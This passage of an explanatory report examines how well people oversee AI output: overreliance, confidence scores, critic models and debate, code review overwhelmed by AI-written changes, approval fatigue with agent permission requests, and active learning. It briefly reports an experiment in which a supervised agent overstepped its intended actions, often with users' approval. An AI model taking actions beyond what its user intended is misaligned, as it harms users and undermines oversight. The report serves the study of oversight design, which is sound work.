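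Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do without them. Explanations that were hard to understand increased overreliance because people stopped using them. Bonuses for doing the task well also reduced overreliance. On this view, people accept wrong answers partly to save effort, and an employer can influence that choice.

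Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose the company's machine tells a customer that they have 60 days to return a coat. A reviewer can check this in a few seconds if the machine links to the relevant sentence in the returns policy, whereas a paragraph about its reasoning would give them more to read without helping them check the answer. Fok and Weld add that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. For example, a link can't confirm that a late parcel will arrive on Friday.

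In a later experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried to make checking easier and failed. They paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The answers came with detailed reasoning, and 75% were right. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written.

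Participants given a list of points to check were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who did the same research without any AI help were also right 73% of the time. Experts judged only about 40% of the listed points likely to be useful, so a better list might have helped. Participants also still had most of the work to do, because the list didn't direct them to the evidence for each point.

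Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants took support for any claim in an answer as support for its conclusion. A reviewer at the company could make the same mistake by confirming that the returns policy exists and that the order date is right, then approving an answer that applies the policy wrongly. A bonus of $15 per right answer, offered to the second wave of participants, did not prevent this misplaced confidence, so it is less certain that paying for accuracy, which helped in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, would work on harder questions.

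AutoAnalysis found a link between explanations and larger gains. This doesn't show that people became better at catching errors, because following a good AI more often also produces such gains.

### Showing confidence and marking doubtful passages

Reviewers can use a machine's confidence scores to decide where to look for errors if the scores are lower for wrong answers. Suppose a person is right on 55 of 100 questions and a machine on 66. If the machine gives every answer the same score, the person can do no better than accept all its answers and get 66 right.

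Suppose another machine, also right on 66, gives 60 answers with high confidence, of which 58 are right, and 40 with low confidence, of which 8 are right. A person who follows the high-confidence answers and decides the other 40 alone gets 58 + 22 = 80 right, if those 40 questions are no harder than usual for people. Even a machine right on only 55 could help more than the first machine. If it gave 52 answers with high confidence and 50 of those were right, the person would get about 76 right.

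Li and Steyvers give a general formula for someone who uses the machine's confidence perfectly. If the person is right with probability *c* and the machine with probability θ, their joint accuracy is

*c* × [θΦ(*r*) + (1 − θ)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + θ × [1 − Φ(*r*)],

where *r* = (logit *c* − logit θ)/*d* − *d*/2.

Here *d* is the distance between the machine's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. Φ is the normal distribution function, and logit *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The first part covers the cases the person decides, and the second covers those left to the machine.

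If a person is right 55% of the time and a machine 66% of the time, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 71% when a right answer has a 76% chance of carrying higher confidence than a wrong one, and 82% when that chance is 99%. With feedback after every trial, participants in the dot-counting experiment reached 69% and 78% in these two cases, achieving most of the possible gain.

The formula treats the person as equally reliable on every question. Someone who knows which questions they are good at could do even better. However, a person who knows nothing about the subject does not benefit from confidence scores, because they should always follow the machine. Reviewers who have never done the task themselves may be in nearly the same situation.

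A company can fix confidence scores that are consistently too high by rescaling them, but rescaling doesn't change their order. If wrong answers get the same scores as right ones, the developer usually has to change the model or its training. Li and Steyvers found that language models differ widely in how well their scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They also cite a 2025 study in which models that expressed their confidence well in words helped people recognise which answers were likely to be right.

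Confidence scores can also lead reviewers to accept the AI's answers without checking them. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants said they trusted the AI when its confidence was above a cut-off, typically between 80% and 100%. This saves effort but lets through every mistake the AI makes with confidence above the cut-off.

Marking the doubtful part of a text would direct reviewers more precisely than a single score. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar display that, when the AI's confidence was in the lower half, also highlighted the phrases that most strongly supported the opposite verdict. The 25 reviews in that half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes. Participants agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

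One reason may be that the AI was still right on 18 of the 25, so people who disagreed with it were often wrong. Those who correctly suspected a mistake still had to work out the right answer, although this was easier than it would be for the company's reviewers because there were only two possible verdicts. The AI's confidence was high on the eighth mistake, which got no warning.

### Machine critics and debate

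A model called a critic can help reviewers by looking for flaws in a machine's output and describing them. In 2022, Saunders and others studied models that criticise their own output. In a debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Both methods rest on the hope that people can recognise a flaw once a model points it out, even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

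A critic can make reviewers better or worse at catching errors, depending on how they treat the answers it doesn't criticise. Suppose the company's critic finds a real flaw in 300 of the week's 500 wrong answers, and reviewers then catch 95% of these, or 285. If they still catch 80% of the other 200, the total caught rises from 400 to 445. But if they check less carefully when the critic finds no flaw, and catch only half of those 200, the total falls to 385. The critic helps only if reviewers catch more than 57.5% of the errors it missed. In a similar setting, mammogram readers found far fewer of the cancers that their AI had not marked.

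False criticism adds to reviewers' work. If the critic also objects to 5% of the sound answers, reviewers have to consider 475 mistaken objections a week. A model that can do a task may also not be good at criticising other attempts at it. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models often failed to expose subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve themselves.

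In early experiments on debate, from 2023 and 2024, judges who heard a debate did better than judges who heard a single advocate. However, the researchers had the single advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a reviewer at work usually sees the answer that a machine rates as most likely, and that answer is usually right.

In 2024, Kenton and others let a single advocate choose its side and used weak language models as judges instead of people. Debate then had no consistent advantage over a single advocate. It improved judgements when the advocate chose the wrong answer but made them worse when the advocate chose the right one.

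Recchia and colleagues tested a simple form of debate. They gave 192 participants four difficult questions each, with two possible answers per question. Participants first guessed, and were right 55% of the time. Half of them then read a chatbot's arguments for both answers. Finally, all participants questioned the chatbot, whose own answers were right 75% of the time.

| | Final accuracy | Growth in the odds given to the chatbot's answer |
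|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 69% | about 5 times |
| Arguments for both sides, then conversation | 73% | about 3 times |
| Chatbot alone | 75% | – |

The difference between 69% and 73% was not statistically significant. The arguments did make people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, with no clear loss when it was right, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because they were less sure of a chatbot that was usually right.

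In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer even though the chatbot had originally been wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. The chatbot is now long out of date, and people would find fewer contradictions in a newer model that makes consistent mistakes.

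As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using such a method had outperformed people who only heard a modern model argue for its preferred answer. Longer debates or better critics might still help, but a company that buys a critic today should measure how it affects reviewers as well as how many flaws it finds.

### Variety, feedback and time

All these remedies assume that reviewers want to find errors and know what to look for. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless.

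They then designed screens to discourage it. The screens grouped similar answers, put borderline passes in a separate area and reminded users to take breaks. Two of the four groups left out the "accept" button for single tests, so that users wouldn't feel they had to judge each one. This saves effort, but any answer nobody opens is accepted by default.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed a real review job for three months. Eight university tutors each commented on at least five conversations a week between statistics students and an AI learning assistant. By the sixth week, the tutors described the work as boring and tiring, and most did not know whether their comments had any effect.

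In week 9, the researchers gave the tutors several new features. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. The researchers also updated the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' comments. The tutors liked seeing this, but they wanted regular updates and still doubted that their work mattered.

The study measured how the tutors felt, not how many errors they caught, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. It therefore shows what makes review unpleasant more clearly than what makes it accurate. Some of the improvements may make review less accurate. If reviewers choose the most interesting cases, dull ones may go unread, and the cases they read no longer form a random sample. Tutors also enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that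 people who learn a subject from a system may judge it less independently.

The tutors also noticed that they contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. A better screen can reveal such disagreements, but someone in charge has to settle them. At the company, if two reviewers disagree about whether a rude but accurate reply is a serious error, their results will be inconsistent however carefully they read.

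Feedback on missed errors is scarce in ordinary review. If the company audits 400 of the answers it sends out each week, it will find about four errors that reviewers missed. With a dozen reviewers, each would hear about one of their own misses every three weeks. If the company planted 100 known errors a week, each reviewer would learn whether they had caught about eight of them, and the extra reading would take five hours in total. Planting errors would also make errors slightly more common, although reviewers might learn to recognise the planted ones if they all looked alike.

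More time helps only if people use it for checking. In the second wave of Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few did. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second pause worked on a task where people could think about the meal while they waited. A pause before reviewers see a long draft would probably help less, because they would have nothing to examine during it.

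### Catching more errors or only rejecting more

The experiments differ too much for a ranking, but most of them show what happened to right outputs as well as wrong ones:

| Remedy | When the machine was wrong | When the machine was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing designs | Clearly better | Probably slightly worse | No clear change |
| Explanations alongside confidence | Worse on two of three tasks | Better | No clear change |
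| Arguments for both sides | Better | No clear loss | No clear change |
| List of points to research | No better | Less confidence in right answers | No better |

Of these remedies, the list of research points comes closest to only increasing doubt. Participants who had it moved as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards its right ones. Explanations increased acceptance instead. Machine confidence that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones is the only remedy here that clearly raised overall accuracy, and it requires improving the machine rather than just the display.

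The forcing designs fall in between. Judging from Buçinca and colleagues' averages, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right and rose by 19 points when it was wrong. As with review itself, the gain on wrong outputs has to outweigh the loss on the more numerous right ones. In the experiment, the gain was about 3.8 times the loss and there were three right suggestions for every wrong one, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. At the company, where right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, the same changes in accuracy would mean that reviewers catch 95 more errors a week but lose 475 more sound answers.

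That could still be worthwhile. If a serious error costs $60, catching the 95 errors saves $5,700, so the company would gain as long as replacing a sound answer cost less than $12. But it might get the same result for free by telling reviewers to be stricter. To find out whether making reviewers answer first does more than that, the company could randomly assign half of them to do so, ask the other half to be stricter, and plant the same known errors in both groups' work. If both groups reject the same share of sound answers, any difference in the errors they catch is evidence about the effect of answering first. The company would need about 900 planted errors in each group, or 90 hours of reading in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of errors caught.

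## When machine output exceeds the time people have to review it

Better screens and planted errors help only while reviewers have time to read. Suppose the company's machine starts writing 30,000 answers a week instead of 10,000 and still makes serious errors in 5% of them, or 1,500. The reviewers still have 500 hours, so they can spend one minute on each answer instead of three. If they catch 40% of the errors at that speed, 900 reach customers. They could instead spend three minutes each on only the riskiest third of the answers. If that third contains 90% of the errors and reviewers catch 80% of those, they catch 1,080 and 420 reach customers.

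| What reviewers do | Hours a week | Errors caught | Errors reaching customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything for three minutes | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Read everything for one minute | 500 | 600 | 900 |
| Read the riskiest third for three minutes | 500 | 1,080 | 420 |
| Read a random third for three minutes | 500 | 400 | 1,100 |

Carefully reading a third of the answers catches more errors here than skimming them all only because the risk score is good. Reviewers catch twice the share of errors in three minutes as in one, so careful reading catches more only if the third they read contains more than half of all the errors. With the score from the earlier routing example, the riskiest third would contain about 82% of the errors, and about 510 errors would go undetected. Without a usable score, skimming every answer for one minute would be better than carefully reading a random third,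 as long as skimming catches more than 27% of the errors.

The company could also keep its standards and hold every answer until someone has spent three minutes reading it. Each week, 20,000 answers would then join the queue. After four weeks, a new answer would wait eight weeks for a reviewer.

### A software company that doubled its output

Software companies met this problem early because AI now writes much of their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before the author merges it into the product. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

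The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. He et al. attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' use of AI. The size of that effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

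The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle, and the way the company reviewed them shifted:

| Share of changes that received | Early in the period | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
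| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 at the end. People commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they were doing more careful review in total even though the share fell. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on around three changes a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Some of those approvals may follow a careful reading, so the figures measure visible review rather than attention.

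Review also slowed down before the company began to use it less. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of changes went from first code to completion. It peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. But for changes that received a written comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rush. The company recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through careful review. Late in the period, it began letting some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

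All of this evidence comes from one company, and the review figures are simple trends, so they can't separate the effect of AI from other changes there in the same months. The company also had unusually generous tool budgets, and a firm with less AI-written code may feel less strain.

### Why a flat revert rate doesn't prove that quality held

The share of changes that reverted an earlier one fell slightly, though it might have risen if weaker review had let more faults through. This is reassuring about sudden, obvious breakage, but a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change.

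Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and 10 are faulty. The team notices and reverts five of them, so the revert rate is 5%. A year later it merges 300 changes a month and 45 are faulty, but its members know the code less well and notice only 15. The revert rate is still 5%, although the share of faulty changes has risen from 10% to 15% and the number of unnoticed faults from 5 to 30.

Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the company, a developer's use of AI was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts, 1.8 times as many changes overall and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or faults in the new AI-written code.

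He and colleagues looked for a link between AI-written changes and later bug fixes. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than after another change, but also 4.8 points more likely to propose a new feature there. These developers seem to have been busier overall. But the test tracked only the same developer over one or two weeks, so it would miss a fault that a colleague repaired or that surfaced months later. The researchers claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

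### What reviewers say about the load

Company records don't show how the extra work feels or what reviewers give up to get through it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and a survey of 2,590 developers. Only about 9% of those invited took part, and many questions went to a few hundred respondents, so people with strong views may be over-represented.

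The survey asked developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding what had become more or less common since. The rest saw no change:

| | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Authors who can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code that is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
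| Descriptions that lack necessary context | 20% | 47% |

Keeping up had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. The same share, 56%, found review more draining than before. The last row of the table shows an improvement, probably because AI tools write descriptions that authors used to skip. However, some interviewees complained that these descriptions leave out why the author made the change.

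The interviews give a less favourable picture of authors than the survey does. Interviewees described colleagues who passed review comments to an AI agent and sent back whatever it produced, whereas survey respondents said authors ignored their comments less often than before. Newman and colleagues point out that they chose most interviewees because they had heavy review loads, and such people may see more of the careless work.

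Most respondents (71%) said their reviews now focus on design and purpose rather than small errors. This could be a sensible division of labour if AI catches the small errors, but reviewers may also have stopped reading every line because they no longer have time. Interviewees described both situations. One reviewer recalled an AI-written change that fixed a fault but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail, a problem the team noticed only after merging the change.

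AI reviewers do not seem to have removed the overload. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to review code, and most of those asked said it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect this is because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, rather than because AI overloads them. The survey can't settle this, but it doesn't suggest that buying an AI reviewer is enough to remove the overload. Of those asked, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was not thorough enough after they had relied on AI.

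### Reviews of AI-written code in public projects

The review history of open-source software is public, so researchers have examined far more changes there. Their results differ, partly because they count different things as review.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that AI agents wrote for popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes, only AI reviews for another 23%, and visible human involvement in the remaining 16%.

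The low overall rate of human review for agents' changes is due more to which projects use agents than to a lower standard for their work. In projects that received changes from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the people's.

The content of people's comments did differ. About 26% of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on changes by people. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much evaluation took place.

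Duma and colleagues also count a change that someone approved without comment as unreviewed. By that rule, the share of changes reviewed by humans at the company in He and colleagues' study would have fallen from 39% to 21%. If silent approvals count as review, it fell from 89% to 68%. Neither rule is wrong, but a reader who compares two studies without checking which rule each uses could conclude that reviewers were more careful in one, when the studies only counted reviews differently.

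Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the share of agent-written changes merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, which is about the usual level for changes written by people. Projects seem to have become more careful. The paper contrasts this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which the same reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more changes get a reviewer but each reviewer does less.

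The same paper found that for 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for people's changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured how many changes people reviewed, and how much they wrote about them, in public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use in both early 2024 and mid-2026. But human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their 2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use.

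Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying this by the change in comments per line suggests that the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose slightly, although the two figures cover somewhat different groups. This fits the three commented reviews a month at the company in He and colleagues' study, where the amount of written review also changed little while the amount of code multiplied. Comments per line could also fall for harmless reasons, such as AI writing wordier code.

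Some developers treat a merged change as a sign that its review worked. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) report in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that projects merged 68% of 1,176 agent-written changes that only people had commented on, but 45% of 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on. They conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because people may choose to review changes they already want, and a project that has lost interest in a change may leave it to AI reviewers.

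### Agents that ask for permission

An AI agent may also pause during a task to ask its user for permission before it runs a command, edits a file or contacts an outside service. The user is then in the loop, and the time they take to decide delays the work.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these requests. Participants were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk actions that fitted the task. They were stricter about sensitive data, administrator rights, destructive actions and anything outside the assigned task. How closely they examined requests also depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time they had.

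These are accounts of what people believe they do. An eye-tracking study that Salerno and colleagues cite found that developers read AI-written code differently from how they said they would review it. People who describe careful rules for granting permission may likewise apply them less carefully when they are busy.

The requests become routine because few are harmful and reading them all takes time. Suppose an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful, or about one each working week. Reading each request for 15 seconds takes 25 minutes a day, or about two hours for every harmful request. Clicking "yes" takes a second and is the right answer 99.8% of the time. A wrong click often has no visible effect at first, so the user doesn't learn to slow down. Research on browser security warnings, which Salerno and colleagues also cite, shows that people pay less attention to a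 warning the more often they see it.

Approval fatigue makes a user's past answers a poor guide to what they want. If someone has approved the same kind of command 50 times, a tool might start approving it automatically, even though they may have stopped reading by the thirtieth. A general permission can also cover actions the user never meant to allow. For example, a user who lets an agent delete files in a temporary folder has not agreed to lose the only copy of a report stored there. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools separate what an agent may technically do from what the user intended, and show clearly which actions the user can undo.

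An experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, gives little support for replacing constant approval requests with rules written in advance. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one by one, some had a model review them, and some wrote rules beforehand. The rules stopped fewer of the actions in which the agent overstepped than either alternative. People had also explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on rules alone, but it doesn't show that people read requests well.

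Many users end up letting an agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong, which moves them from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Figures from companies that build agents describe this kind of supervision, but they don't show how much people understand of what they supervise. For example, Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic found its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved.

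Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how people intervene in their agents' work. A falling intervention rate could mean that the agents make fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them. A high rate is ambiguous too, because people may step in after reading the code and finding a flaw, or only because the program crashed.

### Having the author check first

Newman and colleagues asked developers which measures had helped most with review. Each respondent could name two:

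| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Named it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| The author checks the change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| The author explains its purpose and main decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Reviewers see a change only when it is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours | 31% | 11% |

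Few respondents had seen size limits in use, so few could name them as helpful. Assuming respondents chose only among measures they had seen, about six in ten of those who had seen size limits named them, close to the two-thirds for the author's own check. Extra staff or hours had the lowest share, at about a third. These answers are opinions about helpfulness, and nobody measured whether any of these steps led reviewers to catch more errors.

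The author is a good first human reviewer because they already know what the result should be. Norwegian newspapers rely on this. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how VG, the country's largest paper, uses a model to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for each of its roughly 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, as does an editor in some newsrooms.

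At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day and AI writes a short version of each. An editor there estimates these times:

| Step | Time per story |
|---|---|
| The reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| The reporter checks the AI's version | a few seconds to 2 minutes |
| An editor checks it as well | 1 to 2 minutes |

About one short version in ten needs a correction, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point. The newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. The figures are one editor's guesses, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper and VG's owner both help fund his research centre. But the figures are plausible, because a reporter who has just finished a story can spot a false sentence about it without looking anything up.

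The newsroom at Bergens Tidende can check everything its AI produces because the AI works only from what reporters have written and is not allowed to write stories. If the paper published twice as many stories, it would need more reporters, and each of them could check the summaries of their own work. The company with 30,000 answers has no such writers because its machine answers customers directly, so a reviewer has to work out the right answer from scratch.

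Developers who use agents fall in between. Someone asked for each change but may never have read the code, in which case the author's check is worth little. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test for this with comprehension audits. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the organisation would have to stop any release that depended on that work. The audits, which are still a proposal, would give people a reason to understand what they approve, but a team could prepare for the questions without reading more carefully in general.

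### Plans, limits and automatic approval

A person can also approve a plan before the machine starts. Suppose an agent needs 40 actions to move a customer database to a new server. A five-minute discussion of the plan may reveal that the agent would delete the old copy before testing the new one, which a user could easily miss when reviewing 40 separate requests. Similarly, an engineering manager in Newman and colleagues' study asks his team to submit a design document with every change so that reviewers can judge the code against its purpose. An agent may depart from the plan, however, so somebody still has to compare what it did with what the user approved. In an experiment by Zhou and others that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end, but this doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

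Limiting incoming changes keeps the workload within what people can review. A team can refuse changes above a certain size, bring in reviewers only after the automatic tests have passed, or cap the number of unfinished changes each developer has open. These limits shift the burden back to the author, who can often reduce it by splitting up a change or dropping parts that nobody needs.

If the company limited output to 10,000 fully reviewed answers a week, 100 errors would reach customers. If it sent out 30,000 and reviewed only the riskiest third, 420 would. The extra 20,000 answers therefore bring 320 more errors, which at $60 each do $19,200 of harm, or 96 cents per extra answer. The company should accept the growth if an extra answer is worth more than that to it. If reviewers skimmed everything instead, the harm would be $2.40 per extra answer, so sending them the riskiest answers makes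 growth worthwhile in more cases.

The opposite approach is to let the volume rise and approve low-risk work automatically. For the company, this means sending out the 20,000 least risky answers unread. If the risk score works as well as the company thinks, those answers contain 150 errors, a rate of 0.75%. Newman and colleagues cite RADAR, a system at Meta that automates the review of low-risk code changes.

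Checking that assumption takes many hours of review. A random audit of 400 of these answers would take 20 hours and find about three errors. If the true error rate had doubled, the audit would find about six, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The company would have to combine several weeks of audits to detect the change, and a new fault could do a lot of harm in the meantime. Automatic approval therefore suits work in which a single mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. It may be acceptable for an audit to take a month to find a wrong opening time, but not a wrong instruction about medicine.

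### The dispute over ending human code review

Some developers want to go further and stop reviewing code by hand. Newman and colleagues describe both sides of the debate. Martin Monperrus, a researcher, has declared "the end of code review", arguing that coding agents now do the job better. OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement, and StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a project that maintains a free operating system, however, require a person to review every change, citing security and the need for someone to be responsible.

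Some evidence supports ending human review. At the company in He and colleagues' study, about half of all changes received a human approval with no comment. If the reviewer did not read the code, the approval delayed the change and gave a false impression that somebody had checked it. Dropping the step would at least make the record accurate, and the company could spend the time on tests or on ways to detect and undo faults quickly. By the end of the study period, a third of its changes already went without human review, and there had been no sudden rise in reverts. Human review also fails to stop some serious faults, such as the one that disrupted everyone's mail.

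Defenders of review can answer that reverts are the wrong measure, because code that works today but is hard to understand, or that contains an undiscovered security hole, doesn't cause a revert. An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code, as Kohli's panel of models suggests. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the two often come from the same provider.

Review has other purposes besides finding faults. One developer in Newman and colleagues' interviews uses it to keep up with what is happening in the product, so he hesitates to let his review agent run unattended. If nobody reads the code, people may also lose the skill to step in when the agents fail. But requiring human review of every change does not by itself secure these benefits. Of the developers surveyed, 62% said reviews had already become less of a chance to mentor colleagues, even though people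 at their company still did them.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different code and different kinds of review in mind. There is some evidence for dropping silent approvals of small, reversible changes, but much less for dropping careful review of code that handles payments or patient records, because the available measures would reveal the harm slowly. A company could learn more by taking a random sample of low-risk changes, merging half of them without human review, and comparing the faults in both halves a year later.

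## Using human judgements to train the machine

A reviewer's correction is more useful if it also prevents later mistakes. When one of the company's reviewers changes "60 days" to "30 days" in an answer about returns, one customer benefits. If the company then trains its machine on the corrected answer, the machine may stop making that mistake with other customers. Training can also spread a reviewer's own mistakes to other customers' answers.

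Developers train machines on people's judgements in two main ways. In active learning, a program picks the cases whose labels would improve it most, and people label them. In preference learning, people compare outputs, and developers train the machine to produce more of the kind they prefer.

### Active learning

Labelling cases at random wastes effort when the interesting ones are rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random 500 will usually contain none of them, as Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, point out. Their alternative, uncertainty sampling, works like this:

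1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Apply it to all the unlabelled ones.
3. Have a person label the few about which it is least certain.
4. Retrain it on all the labels so far and return to step 2, until the person stops.

For a yes-or-no question, the least certain cases are those with a probability closest to 50%. With more possible answers, a common measure of uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ P(*y*) × log P(*y*), which is highest when all the answers *y* are equally likely.

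Suppose the company wants a program to recognise customers who would like to return something:

| Message | Probability before | Probability after one label |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I send this back?" | 96% | 97% |
| "Are you open on Sunday?" | 2% | 2% |
| "The coat is too small." | 51% | 95% |
| "These shoes pinch." | 44% | 71% |

The program selects the message about the coat, and a person labels it "yes". After retraining, the program also gives a higher probability to the message about the shoes, which nobody has labelled. A label for either of the first two messages would have improved the program very little. Deferral uses the same uncertainty to get the current case right, so one human answer can both settle that case and help train the program.

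Lewis and Gale tested the method on the titles of news agency stories, using ten rare categories. A classifier trained on 999 titles, nearly all chosen because the classifier was uncertain about them, usually did about as well as or better than one trained on all 319,463. In some cases, random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to do as well. But Lewis and Gale acknowledge that when fewer labels gave better results, the training procedure was probably making poor use of the full set, so the comparison overstates the benefit of their method.

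### Where active learning fails

A program may stay uncertain about some cases however many labels it gets. If customers send photographs of receipts and the program can't read images, it may keep selecting those messages for labelling and learn nothing from them. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this problem in programs that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of active learning methods failed to beat random selection. The methods tended to select groups of questions that the models could not learn, such as those about text in an image.

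Labelled examples may also help only the model that chose them. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, trained one model on examples that another had selected. On customer reviews, one type of neural network was right 74.1% of the time after training on random examples and 74.8% after training on examples it had chosen itself. With examples chosen by a different type of network, its accuracy fell to 71.5%. The examples transferred better when the task was finding names in text, so the loss does not always occur. The risk matters because companies often keep labelled data longer than a model.

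Finally, the labelled cases are a biased sample. They contain too many difficult cases to show how accurate the program is overall, so the company would need a separate random sample to measure that. Lewis and Gale also could not say how a person would know when to stop labelling.

### Active learning with pretrained models

Language models are now pretrained on large amounts of text, so they need far fewer labels to get started. Developers use labels mainly for fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a particular task. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Of the 138 who had ever been short of labelled data, 80% agreed that many problems would still require training on labelled examples, and only 30% considered machine-generated examples a viable solution for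 their own tasks.

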